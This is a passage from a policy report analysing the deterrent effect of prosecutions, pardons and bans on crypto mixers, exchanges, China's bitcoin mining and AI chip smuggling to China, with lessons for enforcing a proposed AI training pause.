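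The sanctions worked largely through intermediaries. Popular wallets blocked Tornado Cash or displayed warnings, and Ethermine, a large company that processed Ethereum transactions, stopped handling its deposits and withdrawals. Some large "builders", which assemble transactions into batches for the network, waited to see whether the sanctions were legal, and stopped including Tornado Cash transactions when a court upheld the sanctions in August 2023. An appeals court later reversed that ruling. Brownworth and colleagues found that batches with Tornado Cash transactions tended to carry lower fees, and concluded that the people who continued to process them did so for philosophical reasons. A fine larger than the profit may not deter people with such motives.

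Criminals had less reason to be deterred. According to the analytics company Elliptic, North Korean hackers, who were already under sanctions, returned to Tornado Cash in 2024 after the authorities seized another mixer they had been using. The threat of punishment probably had the most effect on users with a reputation or a lawful business to protect.

Prosecutors charged two of Tornado Cash's developers in August 2023. Two years later a jury convicted one of them, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, but couldn't agree on the more serious charges of money laundering and sanctions violations. Use of Tornado Cash had collapsed before the charges, so the usage figures provide little evidence about whether the prosecution deterred anyone.

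Samourai Wallet, a bitcoin app with its own mixer, depended on a central server that its founders ran. In April 2024 American authorities arrested the founders, Keonne Rodriguez and William Hill, and seized the website and servers. The arrests and seizure incapacitated the mixer, which stopped at once. Anonymous programmers later copied the public code and started a similar service.

Other companies reacted within days. Wasabi, a rival bitcoin wallet, blocked American users and soon closed its mixing service. The French company behind Phoenix, a bitcoin wallet that doesn't offer mixing, withdrew it from American app stores because it was no longer sure whether wallet makers had to register. These companies had not been charged, so their reactions look like general deterrence. But the evidence is anecdotal, and some of the activity they gave up may have been legal. In 2019 FinCEN had said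 that people who only supply anonymising software are not money transmitters. Before the arrests, its staff had told prosecutors that its guidance suggested Samourai didn't need to register.

### The new policy and the pardons

On 7 April 2025 Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche told federal prosecutors to stop pursuing exchanges and mixers for what their users did or for "unwitting" breaches of regulations. Prosecutors could charge a company with operating without a licence or registration only if it knew of the requirement and wilfully broke it. The Justice Department also closed its specialist cryptocurrency team. Congress had not changed section 1960, but the department had in effect added a requirement to prove wilfulness. Phoenix returned to American app stores that month. Its owners seem to have been responding to the lower chance of prosecution, since the maximum sentence was still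 five years.

A few days earlier, in late March, Trump had pardoned Hayes, Delo, Reed and Dwyer, as well as BitMEX itself, which a judge had fined $100 million two months before. In October he pardoned Zhao. The White House said the previous administration had prosecuted Zhao in a "war on cryptocurrency". Democratic senators have since asked the Justice Department and the Treasury about their oversight of Binance, citing reports of the company's ties to members of the administration, according to Law360's *Dems Press Treasury, DOJ On Binance Sanctions Compliance*.

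Hayes and Zhao had already completed their detention, so the pardons did not shorten it, but the pardons still matter to anyone considering a similar crime. If an executive expects a 40 per cent chance of conviction and, if convicted, a 50 per cent chance of a pardon before serving any time, the expected chance of prison falls from 40 to 20 per cent. In Becker's model, this has the same effect as halving the sentence. The reduction is greatest for rich and well-connected people, who are also the most likely to run a company large enough to train a frontier model.

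Less prominent offenders could not count on the same treatment. Two weeks after Zhao's pardon, a judge sentenced Rodriguez to five years in prison, the maximum. Hill received four years. Their business had earned a few million dollars in fees, a tiny fraction of Binance's profit from American customers. An appeals court has also upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran the mixer Bitcoin Fog (Law360, *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*). He had received twelve and a half years, mainly for money laundering.

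A sympathetic president also protects executives only temporarily. Prosecutors usually have five years to bring federal charges, so they could charge a crime committed in December 2026 until December 2031, nearly three years into the next president's term. A pardon would prevent that, but a policy of leniency would not. Presidents can't pardon state crimes, and many states also punish unlicensed money transmission. Executives may simply have learned from the pardons to cultivate politicians, but there seems to be no study of how they weigh any of this.

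Zhao's pardon did not cover Binance itself. The Justice Department is reviewing whether the company has kept to its 2023 settlement and investigating possible breaches of sanctions on Iran, according to FintecDaily's *币安遭美国审查是否违反和解协议 或面临巨额罚款* (2026). In September 2026, prosecutors asked a court to confiscate $61 million that they say came from black-market sales of Iranian oil. Companies allegedly sent a much larger sum, $1.5 billion, to Iran through the exchange, according to Bonk's *DOJ says companies used Binance to funnel $1.5 billion in crypto* (2026). As of October, prosecutors had not accused Binance or its staff of wrongdoing, and the investigation may end without charges.

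Before its guilty plea, Binance had never filed a suspicious activity report with FinCEN. EconoTimes' *Binance Investigators Link $1.7 Billion in Transfers to Iranian Wallets* reports that the company's own investigators linked $1.7 billion in transfers over two years to Iranian wallets. If the allegations are true, the 2023 penalty did not make Binance careful enough to stop such transfers, even with the monitor still in place, as Daodu (2026) notes in *Binance Is Under Federal Investigation Over Iran Sanctions Again*.

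### Why the exchanges complied

Fear of prison is the weakest explanation for the companies' compliance. The BitMEX founders and Zhao could expect short sentences, and Zhao lived in the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, according to The Peak's *C ya, CZ*. He flew to Seattle and pleaded guilty anyway. The Justice Department designed the deal to keep Binance operating, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CEO of world's largest crypto exchange pleads guilty* (2023). If Zhao had stayed away, he would have kept his freedom but risked Binance's relationships with banks and large investors, and his own ability to travel.

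Fines mattered more, since $4.3 billion is a lot even for Binance. But they came years after the offence, and the company could afford them. The exchanges also introduced identity checks before they knew how large the fines would be.

Access to banks and customers fits the timing better. An exchange that can't move dollars or pounds loses customers quickly, and a bank can refuse to deal with an exchange before any trial. Still, no study has separated the effect of banking access from that of the investigations, which often prompted the banks to act.

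BitMEX and Binance broke the law to serve American customers, and both pretended to leave the United States so they could keep those customers without following its rules. Access to the American market gave them a reason to obey only when they thought they might lose it. Until then, each also had to worry that customers who disliked identity checks would move to a less scrupulous rival, so prosecuting one exchange at a time gave the others a temporary advantage.

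An AI company that sells to American businesses would be similarly exposed, wherever it trained its models. A foreign laboratory with no American customers would have much less to lose, as would a developer that planned to keep its model secret and use it only for research. OKX was able to pay its fine and open a legal exchange two months later, but AI developers would not have that option under the Sanders–Casar pause. Obeying the pause would still protect the products they already sold, which gives a large company a strong incentive to comply but gives almost none to a start-up with no products on sale.

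## China's ban on bitcoin mining

In 2021 China outlawed bitcoin mining altogether, probably the largest ban on a kind of computing that any government has tried. Miners could not become legal by following rules, unlike the cryptocurrency exchanges that American prosecutors pursued one at a time. Most Chinese miners switched off within weeks. But the world's mining recovered elsewhere within months, and in 2026 China was still the third-largest mining country, with about 12 per cent of the total.

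### How mining works and how researchers locate it

Bitcoin has no bank to keep its accounts, so computers around the world compete to add each new batch of payments to a public record. A computer can win only by guessing numbers until one passes a mathematical test, and the winner receives new bitcoins. As more machines join, the software makes the test harder, so the extra computing uses more electricity without producing more bitcoins. In 2022 the network used about 95 terawatt-hours, roughly a third of what Britain uses. Miners measure their computing power, or hashrate, in exahashes per second (EH/s). One exahash is a billion billion guesses.

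Anyone can estimate the world's total hashrate from how quickly miners find winning numbers, but locating the machines is harder. Most miners join a "pool", which combines their guesses, shares the winnings and can see each miner's internet address. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*, a few pools gave the centre's researchers country totals based on these addresses. These pools covered only 32 to 38 per cent of the world's hashrate, and most had once been headquartered in China. The researchers assumed that miners in the other pools were spread across countries in the same way.

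### What China banned

In May 2021 a committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, promised to crack down on mining, and provincial governments began closing sites. Sichuan officials identified 26 suspected mining projects in June, after similar action in Qinghai, Yunnan and Inner Mongolia, according to China Daily's *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining* (2021).

The national rules came in September, when most miners had already stopped. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning body, issued a notice with ten other authorities. The notice prohibited new projects and barred power companies from supplying miners, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). Existing projects had to close by a deadline and, until then, pay a surcharge of 0.30 yuan (about 5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour. Some provinces charged much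 more. The notice also banned mining disguised as a data centre and told small hydropower plants not to sell to miners, according to China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Virtual Currency "Mining" Activities* (2021).

These sanctions were administrative, and the notice did not make mining a crime. A separate notice that month, the People's Bank of China's *Notice on Further Preventing and Resolving the Risks of Virtual Currency Trading*, threatened prosecution only for trading and related business that broke existing criminal law. It mentioned mining only as something to monitor. Officials enforced the ban by cutting off power, confiscating machines or damaging companies' official credit records. In 2022, for example, Shanghai's economic and planning authorities told data-centre operators to sign a pledge not to mine, and threatened those who broke it with higher electricity prices and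 credit penalties.

Chinese courts added a civil penalty by refusing to enforce mining contracts. One buyer in Sichuan paid 62,000 yuan for three mining machines in October 2021, a few weeks after the NDRC notice, and sued when they didn't work. The court declared the sale void, gave the buyer the money back and returned the machines to the seller. The buyer probably didn't fear prosecution for mining, since suing meant telling a court about the machines.

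The ban is still in force. *Virtual Currency Business Faces a New Round of Sweeping Crackdowns* (Xie, Zhang and Li, 2026) reports that eight government departments issued a new notice on virtual currencies in February 2026. *中国境内虚拟货币监管新规 42 号文的解读与思考* (廖 and 夏, 2026) explains that this notice replaced the central bank's 2021 notice but kept the policy of closing existing mines and prohibiting new ones.

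### The collapse and the rebound

China's share of bitcoin mining was falling well before the ban. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New data reveals timeline of China's Bitcoin mining exodus* reports that it dropped from 75.5 per cent in September 2019 to 46 per cent in April 2021. In July and August 2021 the pools reported no mining in China. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports that the share suddenly rose back to 22 per cent in September and was 21 per cent in January 2022, where the series ends.

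Later figures come from Hashrate Index, a data service owned by the mining company Luxor. Reuters' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* made the service's estimate of 14 per cent for October 2025 widely known. The table also includes the service's own quarterly reports, namely *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025), Philpot's first- and third-quarter updates from 2026, and the second-quarter update from the same year.

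| Period | China's share | Hashrate in China | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | not given | Cambridge |
| April 2021 | 46% | not given | Cambridge |
| July–August 2021 | 0% | 0 | Cambridge |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | 30 EH/s | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | about 40 EH/s | Cambridge |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 14.1% | 145 EH/s | Hashrate Index |
| First quarter 2026 | 11.7% | 125 EH/s | Hashrate Index |
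| Second quarter 2026 | 12.0% | 120 EH/s | Hashrate Index |
| Third quarter 2026 | 12.2% | 115 EH/s | Hashrate Index |

The main weakness of the Cambridge figures is that miners can appear to be somewhere else by using a proxy server or virtual private network (VPN). Some did this even before the ban. One pool's records showed so much mining in Zhejiang province that the researchers spread the total across other provinces. After the ban, Chinese miners had a much stronger reason to hide their location.

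Even so, most of the collapse was real. Miners who hide their location still add to the world's total hashrate, and *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that this total fell by 38 per cent in June 2021. *US becomes largest bitcoin mining center as China ban bites* puts China's share in May at 44 per cent. If miners in other countries carried on as before, about six sevenths of Chinese mining stopped, and the rest was still running when the pools reported no mining in China.

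Much of the September rebound, however, must be an artefact. Cambridge's figures imply that the world's hashrate grew by about 16 EH/s between August and September, while China's grew by 30. Miners elsewhere would then have had to lose 14 EH/s in a month when mining in Kazakhstan, one of the largest mining countries, was still growing. More likely, at least 14 EH/s of Chinese mining had been running all along under foreign IP addresses. In August 2021 Germany and Ireland together had 9 per cent of reported mining, though Cambridge's researchers knew of no significant mines in either country. The researchers also doubted that miners could have found or built so many hidden sites in China in a month. They suggest that miners first used foreign proxies and then, as they grew more confident, switched to Chinese ones, which are faster and so slightly more profitable.

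The later fall from 21 to 14 per cent may not be real either, because the two figures come from series that use different methods. Hashrate Index combines pool data with machine sales and the use of its software, according to Particle.news' *China Reemerges as No. 3 Bitcoin Mining Power*. Another analytics firm, CryptoQuant, told Reuters that China's share was 15 to 20 per cent in late 2025.

The effect of even a large crackdown is hard to measure. In December 2025, authorities in Xinjiang put pressure on bitcoin miners. *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang* (Harper, 2025) cited industry sources who said about 100 EH/s was going offline, which would have been more than two thirds of the country's mining. *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (TheEnergyMag, 2025) put the loss at about 20 EH/s. Hashrate Index's quarterly figures also fell by 20 EH/s, so either the smaller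 estimate is right or most of the machines soon came back online.

Philpot attributes part of the decline in China's bitcoin mining during 2026 to enforcement in Xinjiang but thinks low profits explain most of the fall in mining worldwide. The price of bitcoin had roughly halved since October 2025. Between the second and third quarters, mining fell by about 4 per cent in China and 8 per cent in the United States, where mining is legal.

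The ban nevertheless seems to have had a large lasting effect inside China. If the country had kept its April 2021 share, it would have had about 430 EH/s in the third quarter of 2026, nearly four times the estimated amount. Its share would probably have kept falling without a ban, so the true effect is smaller. But even if its share had fallen to 25 per cent, China would have twice as much mining as it has.

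### Where the machines went

A mining machine is about the size of a large shoebox and works anywhere with power and an internet connection, so owners could ship their machines abroad or sell them to foreign miners. Between April and August 2021, the American share of mining rose from 16.8 to 35.4 per cent, Kazakhstan's from 8.2 to 18.1 per cent and Russia's from 6.8 to 11 per cent, according to Rauchs.

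Those figures exaggerate how many machines had moved by August. When one country drops out of the total, every other country's share rises even if no machines move. Removing China's 46 per cent would by itself have raised the American share to 31 per cent, Kazakhstan's to 15 per cent and Russia's to nearly 13 per cent, which is higher than the share Russia actually reached.

The amount of computing is a better guide. American mining grew from 26 EH/s in June 2021 to 43 in August and 71 in January 2022. Some of this growth came from new machines, and no source separates these from the ones that Chinese miners shipped. By 21 December 2021, relocated machines and new investment abroad had brought the world's hashrate almost back to its level before the ban.

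Kazakhstan was a less reliable refuge for miners. Its mining peaked at 27 EH/s in October 2021. Miners there then faced power cuts, a week-long internet shutdown, higher taxes and a crackdown on those who were unregistered. By the third quarter of 2026, Kazakhstan's mining had fallen to 15 EH/s and the country was no longer among the top ten. Russia's mining shrank in the months after China's ban, perhaps because Russia's central bank wanted to prohibit mining too, but Russia later became the second-largest mining country.

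China wanted to save energy and cut its own carbon emissions. Sending miners abroad helped with that, but not with climate change. Cambridge's researchers cite a study that found bitcoin's environmental footprint got worse after the ban, because Chinese miners had used a lot of hydropower.

### Why local officials looked away

Before the ban, some local governments attracted miners with tax breaks and cheap electricity. Miners provided income and bought power that had no other buyer. Beijing evidently expected these governments to be reluctant to enforce the ban, because the NDRC included it in its assessments of their energy-saving performance. *More crackdowns aimed at currency mining underway* (Ouyang, 2021) reports that in November 2021 the NDRC singled out state-owned bodies that were mining. *China banned Bitcoin mining and became world’s No.2 Bitcoin miner* (Forkast) reports that in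 March 2022 the national anti-corruption agency warned that some public servants were mining with state resources.

The best-known criminal case was against an official rather than a miner. In 2023 a court sentenced Xiao Yi, a former party chief of the city of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power, which included helping a mining company get subsidies and electricity. He had helped the company before the national ban, and the bribery was serious in itself, so the sentence may not have worried officials who merely failed to look for mines.

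In 2025 the incentives to tolerate mining remained. A miner in Xinjiang told Reuters that much of the region's energy couldn't be sent elsewhere, and that people were building new mines. A source at a machine manufacturer said that cash-strapped local governments had invested too much in data centres, leaving spare electricity and computing capacity. Bitcoin miners have no use for a data centre's ordinary processors, but they can install their own machines in its empty halls and use its power connections.

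The scale of the mining also suggests that some officials know about it. A recent machine such as Bitmain's Antminer S21 makes 200 trillion guesses a second and draws 3.5 kilowatts. Producing 115 EH/s would take 575,000 of these machines and about 2 gigawatts, the output of two large nuclear reactors. According to Forkast, Chinese authorities look for hidden mines by checking for unusual electricity use and connections to mining pools. They could presumably find many of the larger sites if local officials and power companies wanted those sites found.

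China also did not cut off the supply of mining machines, which would have been an obvious way to enforce the ban. Canaan, the second-largest maker of the machines, told Reuters that China permits their manufacture and sale. The company earned 30.3 per cent of its revenue there in 2024, up from 2.8 per cent in 2022. Buyers may have exported some of the machines, but TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) describes shipments to Xinjiang in 2024. Liu Honglin, the founder of a Chinese law firm, predicted to Reuters that the government would gradually relax its policy because it could never stop mining completely. The February 2026 notice instead tightened the policy, although it did not make mining a crime.

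### Small sites that earn from the first day

Every mining machine guesses independently, so an owner can split 10,000 machines among 1,000 buildings and produce as many guesses as before. The owner loses some economies of scale but becomes much harder to find. By November 2021 the remaining miners were mostly "family workshops", according to Global Times' *China's top economic planner further regulates virtual currency mining* (2021). Cambridge's researchers also describe small, scattered sites, often using off-grid electricity.

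Splitting a mine into small sites also makes the miner less likely to lose everything. If inspectors find a quarter of all mines each year, someone with one large hall has a one-in-four chance of losing it, while someone with 20 small sites can expect to lose about five.

Each site also starts to earn as soon as it joins a pool, which typically pays out every day. In mid-2026 an Antminer S21 brought in about $6.40 a day at the prices Philpot gives. Electricity at 4 cents per kilowatt-hour cost about $3.40 of that, leaving a profit of $3. The NDRC's surcharge would turn that profit into a loss, so once officials have found a site and started charging, they don't need the threat of prison to make the miner quit. But the miner keeps whatever the machine earned before then. A frontier training run is much harder to split up, because its chips have to exchange results constantly, and it produces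 nothing comparable to sell on the first day.

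## Prosecutions for smuggling AI chips to China

The United States can't forbid Chinese laboratories to train AI models, so since October 2022 it has restricted exports to China of the chips needed for training. Smuggling them carries up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as in the Sanders–Casar bill. Smugglers still got tens of thousands of chips into China, and perhaps well over 100,000 in 2024 alone. Even so, Chinese laboratories ended up with much less computing power than they wanted, probably because Nvidia and its largest customers mostly obeyed the rules.

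### The offence

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 makes it a crime to wilfully export controlled goods without a licence, or to conspire in or help with such an export. Exporters need a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to China or Hong Kong. The requirement still applies after the goods leave the United States, so a trader in Malaysia who forwards an American server to China needs a licence too. An exporter who honestly believes a customer's false papers commits no crime but may still owe a civil penalty, which doesn't require proof of intent.

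Prosecutors sometimes use lesser charges. Smuggling goods out of the country carries up to 10 years in prison, and conspiring to defraud the government up to five. All of these charges threaten sellers and middlemen, but American prosecutors cannot reach the Chinese laboratories that create the demand.

### The main cases

Most of the cases follow one pattern, which Dennis (2026) describes in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*. A seemingly legitimate company orders the chips, the paperwork names a false buyer, and a middleman in Southeast Asia sends them on to China.

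The first big case was Operation Gatekeeper in Houston. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips over about eight months. The authorities seized more than $50 million worth of chips, so a good part of the total may never have reached China. Hsu agreed to cooperate and could receive a shorter sentence, according to Covering Katy News. Prosecutors charged two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, in related schemes.

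In a much larger case, prosecutors in March 2026 charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, along with Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in the company's Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. At least $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China during about three weeks in spring 2025, the only period for which the indictment gives a value for the illegal shipments. News reports often describe the case as a $2.5 billion smuggling scheme, but that figure is what a Southeast Asian company spent on Super Micro's servers in 2024 and 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

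Sun signed a plea agreement in September, according to *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell, 2026). *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October. The agreement requires Sun to testify if prosecutors ask, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*.

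On 8 December prosecutors added a defendant, Shuwei Shao, whom they accuse of coordinating shipments for a Singapore company called Megaspeed and for customers in China. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that Shao and Chang are at large. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

The case against Greg Lui, who owns the Californian firm EarthMade Computer, is at an earlier stage. Officers arrested him on 1 October 2026 for allegedly smuggling servers worth more than $300 million, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). The indictment alleges that EarthMade received $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in ten months of 2024, as Kovar (2026) reports in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged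 $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*.

In the smallest case, a Tampa company posed as an estate agent and sent 400 older Nvidia chips to China. One man has pleaded guilty (Axelbank, 2026, *Man pleads guilty in $4 million Tampa scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips*).

The shortest known sentence is the year and a day that a California court gave a Chinese national on 12 June 2026 for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). The defendant was probably the southern California resident who had pleaded guilty in January over chips worth "tens of millions of dollars" (Clough, 2026, *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China*).

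| Case | Value | Latest reported stage | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper, Houston | $160 million or more, including failed attempts | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty; Gong and Yuan charged | Up to 10 years for Hsu's smuggling charge |
| Super Micro servers, New York | $2.5 billion bought; at least $510 million allegedly sent to China | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw, Chang and Shao charged | Up to 20 years on the main charge |
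| EarthMade Computer, Los Angeles | More than $300 million | Lui charged | Up to 20 years on the export charge |
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | About $3.9 million in payments | One man pleaded guilty | Up to 20 years |
| Chinese national, California | Probably tens of millions of dollars | Sentenced in June 2026 | A year and a day |

### How many chips reached China

Customs records don't capture smuggled chips, so every estimate of the total relies on traders' claims, resale listings and court papers. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers sent China between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

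China's legal supply that year was largely the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to stay within the export limits. Analysts put sales at about a million. In training, an H20 computes at about 15 per cent of an H100's speed, so a million matched roughly 150,000 H100s. Assuming the smuggled chips were about as fast as H100s, smuggling almost doubled the training power China could get from Nvidia if the median estimate is right, but added only about 7 per cent if 10,000 chips were smuggled.

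Estimates for 2025 are less complete. The Financial Times reported in July that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. It also found that a server with eight B200 chips, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, sold there for about $489,000. At that price, $1 billion would buy around 16,000 chips. Some of the chips that reached China may have been in the servers described in the Super Micro indictment, which covers the same spring, so adding the two sums could count those chips twice.

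A smuggling network can supply enough chips for a training run that the Sanders–Casar pause would cover without being huge. At $30,000 each, $160 million buys about 5,300 H100s. Without the $50 million worth that the authorities seized in Operation Gatekeeper, about 3,700 would remain, which is still enough for such a run.

### Why arrests can't show whether the threat works

By Dennis's count, prosecutors charged eleven people in four cases between November 2025 and the end of November 2026. EconoTimes counts fourteen defendants in five cases. Either figure is a clear increase, but the increase could mean that smugglers are beginning to fear the law or that more people are smuggling.

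Suppose there are 100 smugglers and each has a 5 per cent chance of arrest in a year. The police will arrest about five. If better investigation raises the chance to 20 per cent, half of the smugglers might quit, and the police would arrest about ten of the remaining 50. They would also arrest about ten if the chance stayed at 5 per cent and the number of smugglers doubled to 200. Arrests can therefore double whether smuggling has halved or doubled.

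The delay between crime and charge makes the count even harder to interpret. Lui's alleged shipments took place in 2023 and 2024. Another group allegedly placed its main order in October 2023, and prosecutors charged its members in March 2026. David Rybicki, a lawyer who defends companies in such cases, expects current investigations to take several years to produce charges (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). Most of the people charged in 2026 had therefore decided to smuggle before they could have heard of anyone going to prison for it. If the recent cases deter people, there will be fewer smuggled shipments in 2026 and 2027 than there would otherwise have been.

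Chip prices in China would be better evidence. If fear of prosecution drives some smugglers out, those who remain can charge more, so a rising price and a falling volume would suggest that enforcement is having an effect. The Financial Times put the premium over American prices at about 50 per cent in mid-2025. But the premium also rises when Chinese companies want more chips and falls when Washington permits more sales. No published series seems to track both price and volume over several years.

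Some messages in the court records show what smugglers thought about the risk. In March 2024, Matthew Kelly, a marketing executive, allegedly drafted a pitch for partners who could help move Nvidia chips to China. Within half an hour, an associate, Stanley Yi Zheng, allegedly told him to remove every mention of China because it would attract the US government's attention. Zheng allegedly added that nobody could use mere talk as evidence against them. If the messages are genuine, both men knew about the law and responded by hiding what they were doing. They seem to have thought punishment was unlikely.

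### Profits, penalties and the agency that enforces them

Federal sentencing guidelines, which judges don't have to follow, recommend roughly five to six and a half years for a first offender who evades national-security export controls, and less after a guilty plea. In an earlier case, which involved chips with military uses rather than AI chips, the Justice Department reported that the engineer Yi-Chi Shih received 63 months after being convicted at trial. The sentence of a year and a day in June 2026 was far shorter. Federal inmates can earn time off for good conduct only if their sentence exceeds 12 months, so with full credit the defendant could serve about ten months, less than if the sentence had been exactly a year.

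Suppose a middleman keeps 10 per cent of a $30 million shipment, or $3 million, and thinks he has a one-in-five chance of going to prison. If he would serve ten months, his expected punishment is two months. With Shih's sentence it would be about a year, and with the 20-year maximum it would be four years. Many people would presumably risk two months for $3 million, and far fewer would risk four years. But a smuggler who reads about actual sentences has little reason to expect the maximum.

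Hao Global also faced a fine of up to twice its gross gain, and prosecutors can seek the gain itself on top of that. Someone who made $3 million could therefore lose up to $9 million if caught. Even with that maximum penalty, and counting only money, smuggling is profitable on average if the chance of being caught is below one in three. This calculation assumes the court can collect. The US attorney in Houston described Hao Global as a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources", and a large fine would not deter a company like that.

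BIS has collected more from established firms. In the year to May 2026, it announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology that went illegally to China, according to Gerut. The largest was a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials for shipping $126 million worth of chipmaking equipment. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the most the law allows in a civil case. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, agreed to pay $95 million. Neither company smuggled AI chips, but companies that sell them probably noticed the penalties.

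BIS is small for its job, which also includes keeping American components out of Russian missiles. In 2025 a single BIS export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia. Congress has since given the bureau an extra $44 million, and the Trump administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for 2027, which would double the export control workforce. Even that budget would be less than the value of the servers that allegedly left for China in three weeks of 2025. More inspectors should still deter smugglers more than a longer maximum sentence would, because the chance of getting caught appears to have been low.

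### Suppliers who turn customers away

Kelly, Zheng and a third man, Tommy Shad English, apparently never got the servers they wanted. In October 2023 English allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million, 600 of which contained chips that needed a licence for China. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* says the men sought chips from a Californian hardware company and planned to send them through Thailand. The supplier's compliance checks stopped the order, and a second attempt, for 500 servers, also failed. The checks prevented the export more than two years before anyone was arrested, and they would have worked just as well on customers who did not fear prison.

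The supplier did have something to fear, because BIS could penalise its legitimate business. Threats of prison and fines can work indirectly, by making a supplier at a chokepoint cautious even when they don't frighten the smuggler.

Checks are much less reliable when an insider wants them to fail. Super Micro also had a compliance team, which inspected the Southeast Asian buyer's servers in August 2025 and counted 2,107. Prosecutors say the inspectors were looking at non-working replicas, the real servers had already gone to China, and Liaw, a member of the company's board, helped carry out the deception. The defendants allegedly also prepared replicas for a visit by Commerce Department officials.

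Unlike banks, chip sellers have no general duty to report suspicious customers to the government. They must look into warning signs and refuse a sale if they believe the goods are going to China illegally, but the customer can then try another supplier that doesn't know about the suspicions. The Chip Security Act, one of several export-control bills before Congress in 2026, would require chip companies to tell BIS when they learn that somebody has diverted their products. This would make smugglers more likely to be caught and take little extra work, because the companies already collect most of the information.

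Nvidia says its own checks have led to prosecutions, and that it gives no service or support to diverted systems. On 30 November 2026 it announced a new compliance officer who will report to its chief executive and its board, according to EconoTimes. Sellers still have mixed motives, since they lose revenue on every order they refuse. Congress and BIS can give them more reason to be careful by making careless sales expensive.

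### Rented chips and permitted sales

Chinese companies have also had lawful ways to use advanced chips. They can rent computing from a data centre in another country. Because the chips never enter China, this generally required no export licence until late 2026. Ownership can also be hard to trace. CBS News found that Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

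The Commerce Department narrowed these routes on 16 November 2026, when it announced that advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil would need a licence unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. Prosecutors in the EarthMade case say its shipments listed Malaysia or Singapore as the destination when neither destination required a licence. A smuggler using the same cover story now would have to apply to BIS for a licence, which would give officials a chance to check the story.

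A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that rent significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Washington has also loosened the controls. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a stronger version of the H100, to China. The Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper the same day, as The Wire China points out, and its press release described exports of the H100 and H200 to China as "strictly prohibited". In January 2026 BIS began considering applications for H200 sales case by case, with a limit on the total volume. The newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits. The government had in effect banned sales of the H20 in April 2025, then agreed in July to allow them again.

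These reversals weaken the threat of punishment. Exporting an H200 without a licence is still a crime, but now that the president has approved sales of the chip, prosecutors will find it harder to persuade a judge that smuggling it gravely endangers national security rather than merely breaking licensing rules. A trader may also guess that a chip banned today will be legal next year.

Permitted sales also make smuggling less profitable. If the Chinese premium on a $30 million shipment falls from 50 per cent to 10 per cent, the smugglers' margin before costs drops from $15 million to $3 million. In Becker's model, that drop could deter more people than a much longer sentence. But permitted sales also let China have the chips, which defeats much of the purpose of the export controls. An AI licensing law with generous permits would involve the same trade-off, since it would stop very little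 training.

### What the controls achieved

Export controls seem to have made computing power scarce in China, though the best Chinese models are still only months behind the best American ones. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft alone bought 485,000 of Nvidia's H100-generation chips in 2024, more than three times the median estimate of how many chips smugglers supplied to all of China. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, said that year that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips.

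China's own factories have not made up the shortfall either. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, could produce no more than 200,000 that year. But the controls gave Chinese companies a strong reason to buy from Huawei, so the controls may have less effect as Huawei's production grows.

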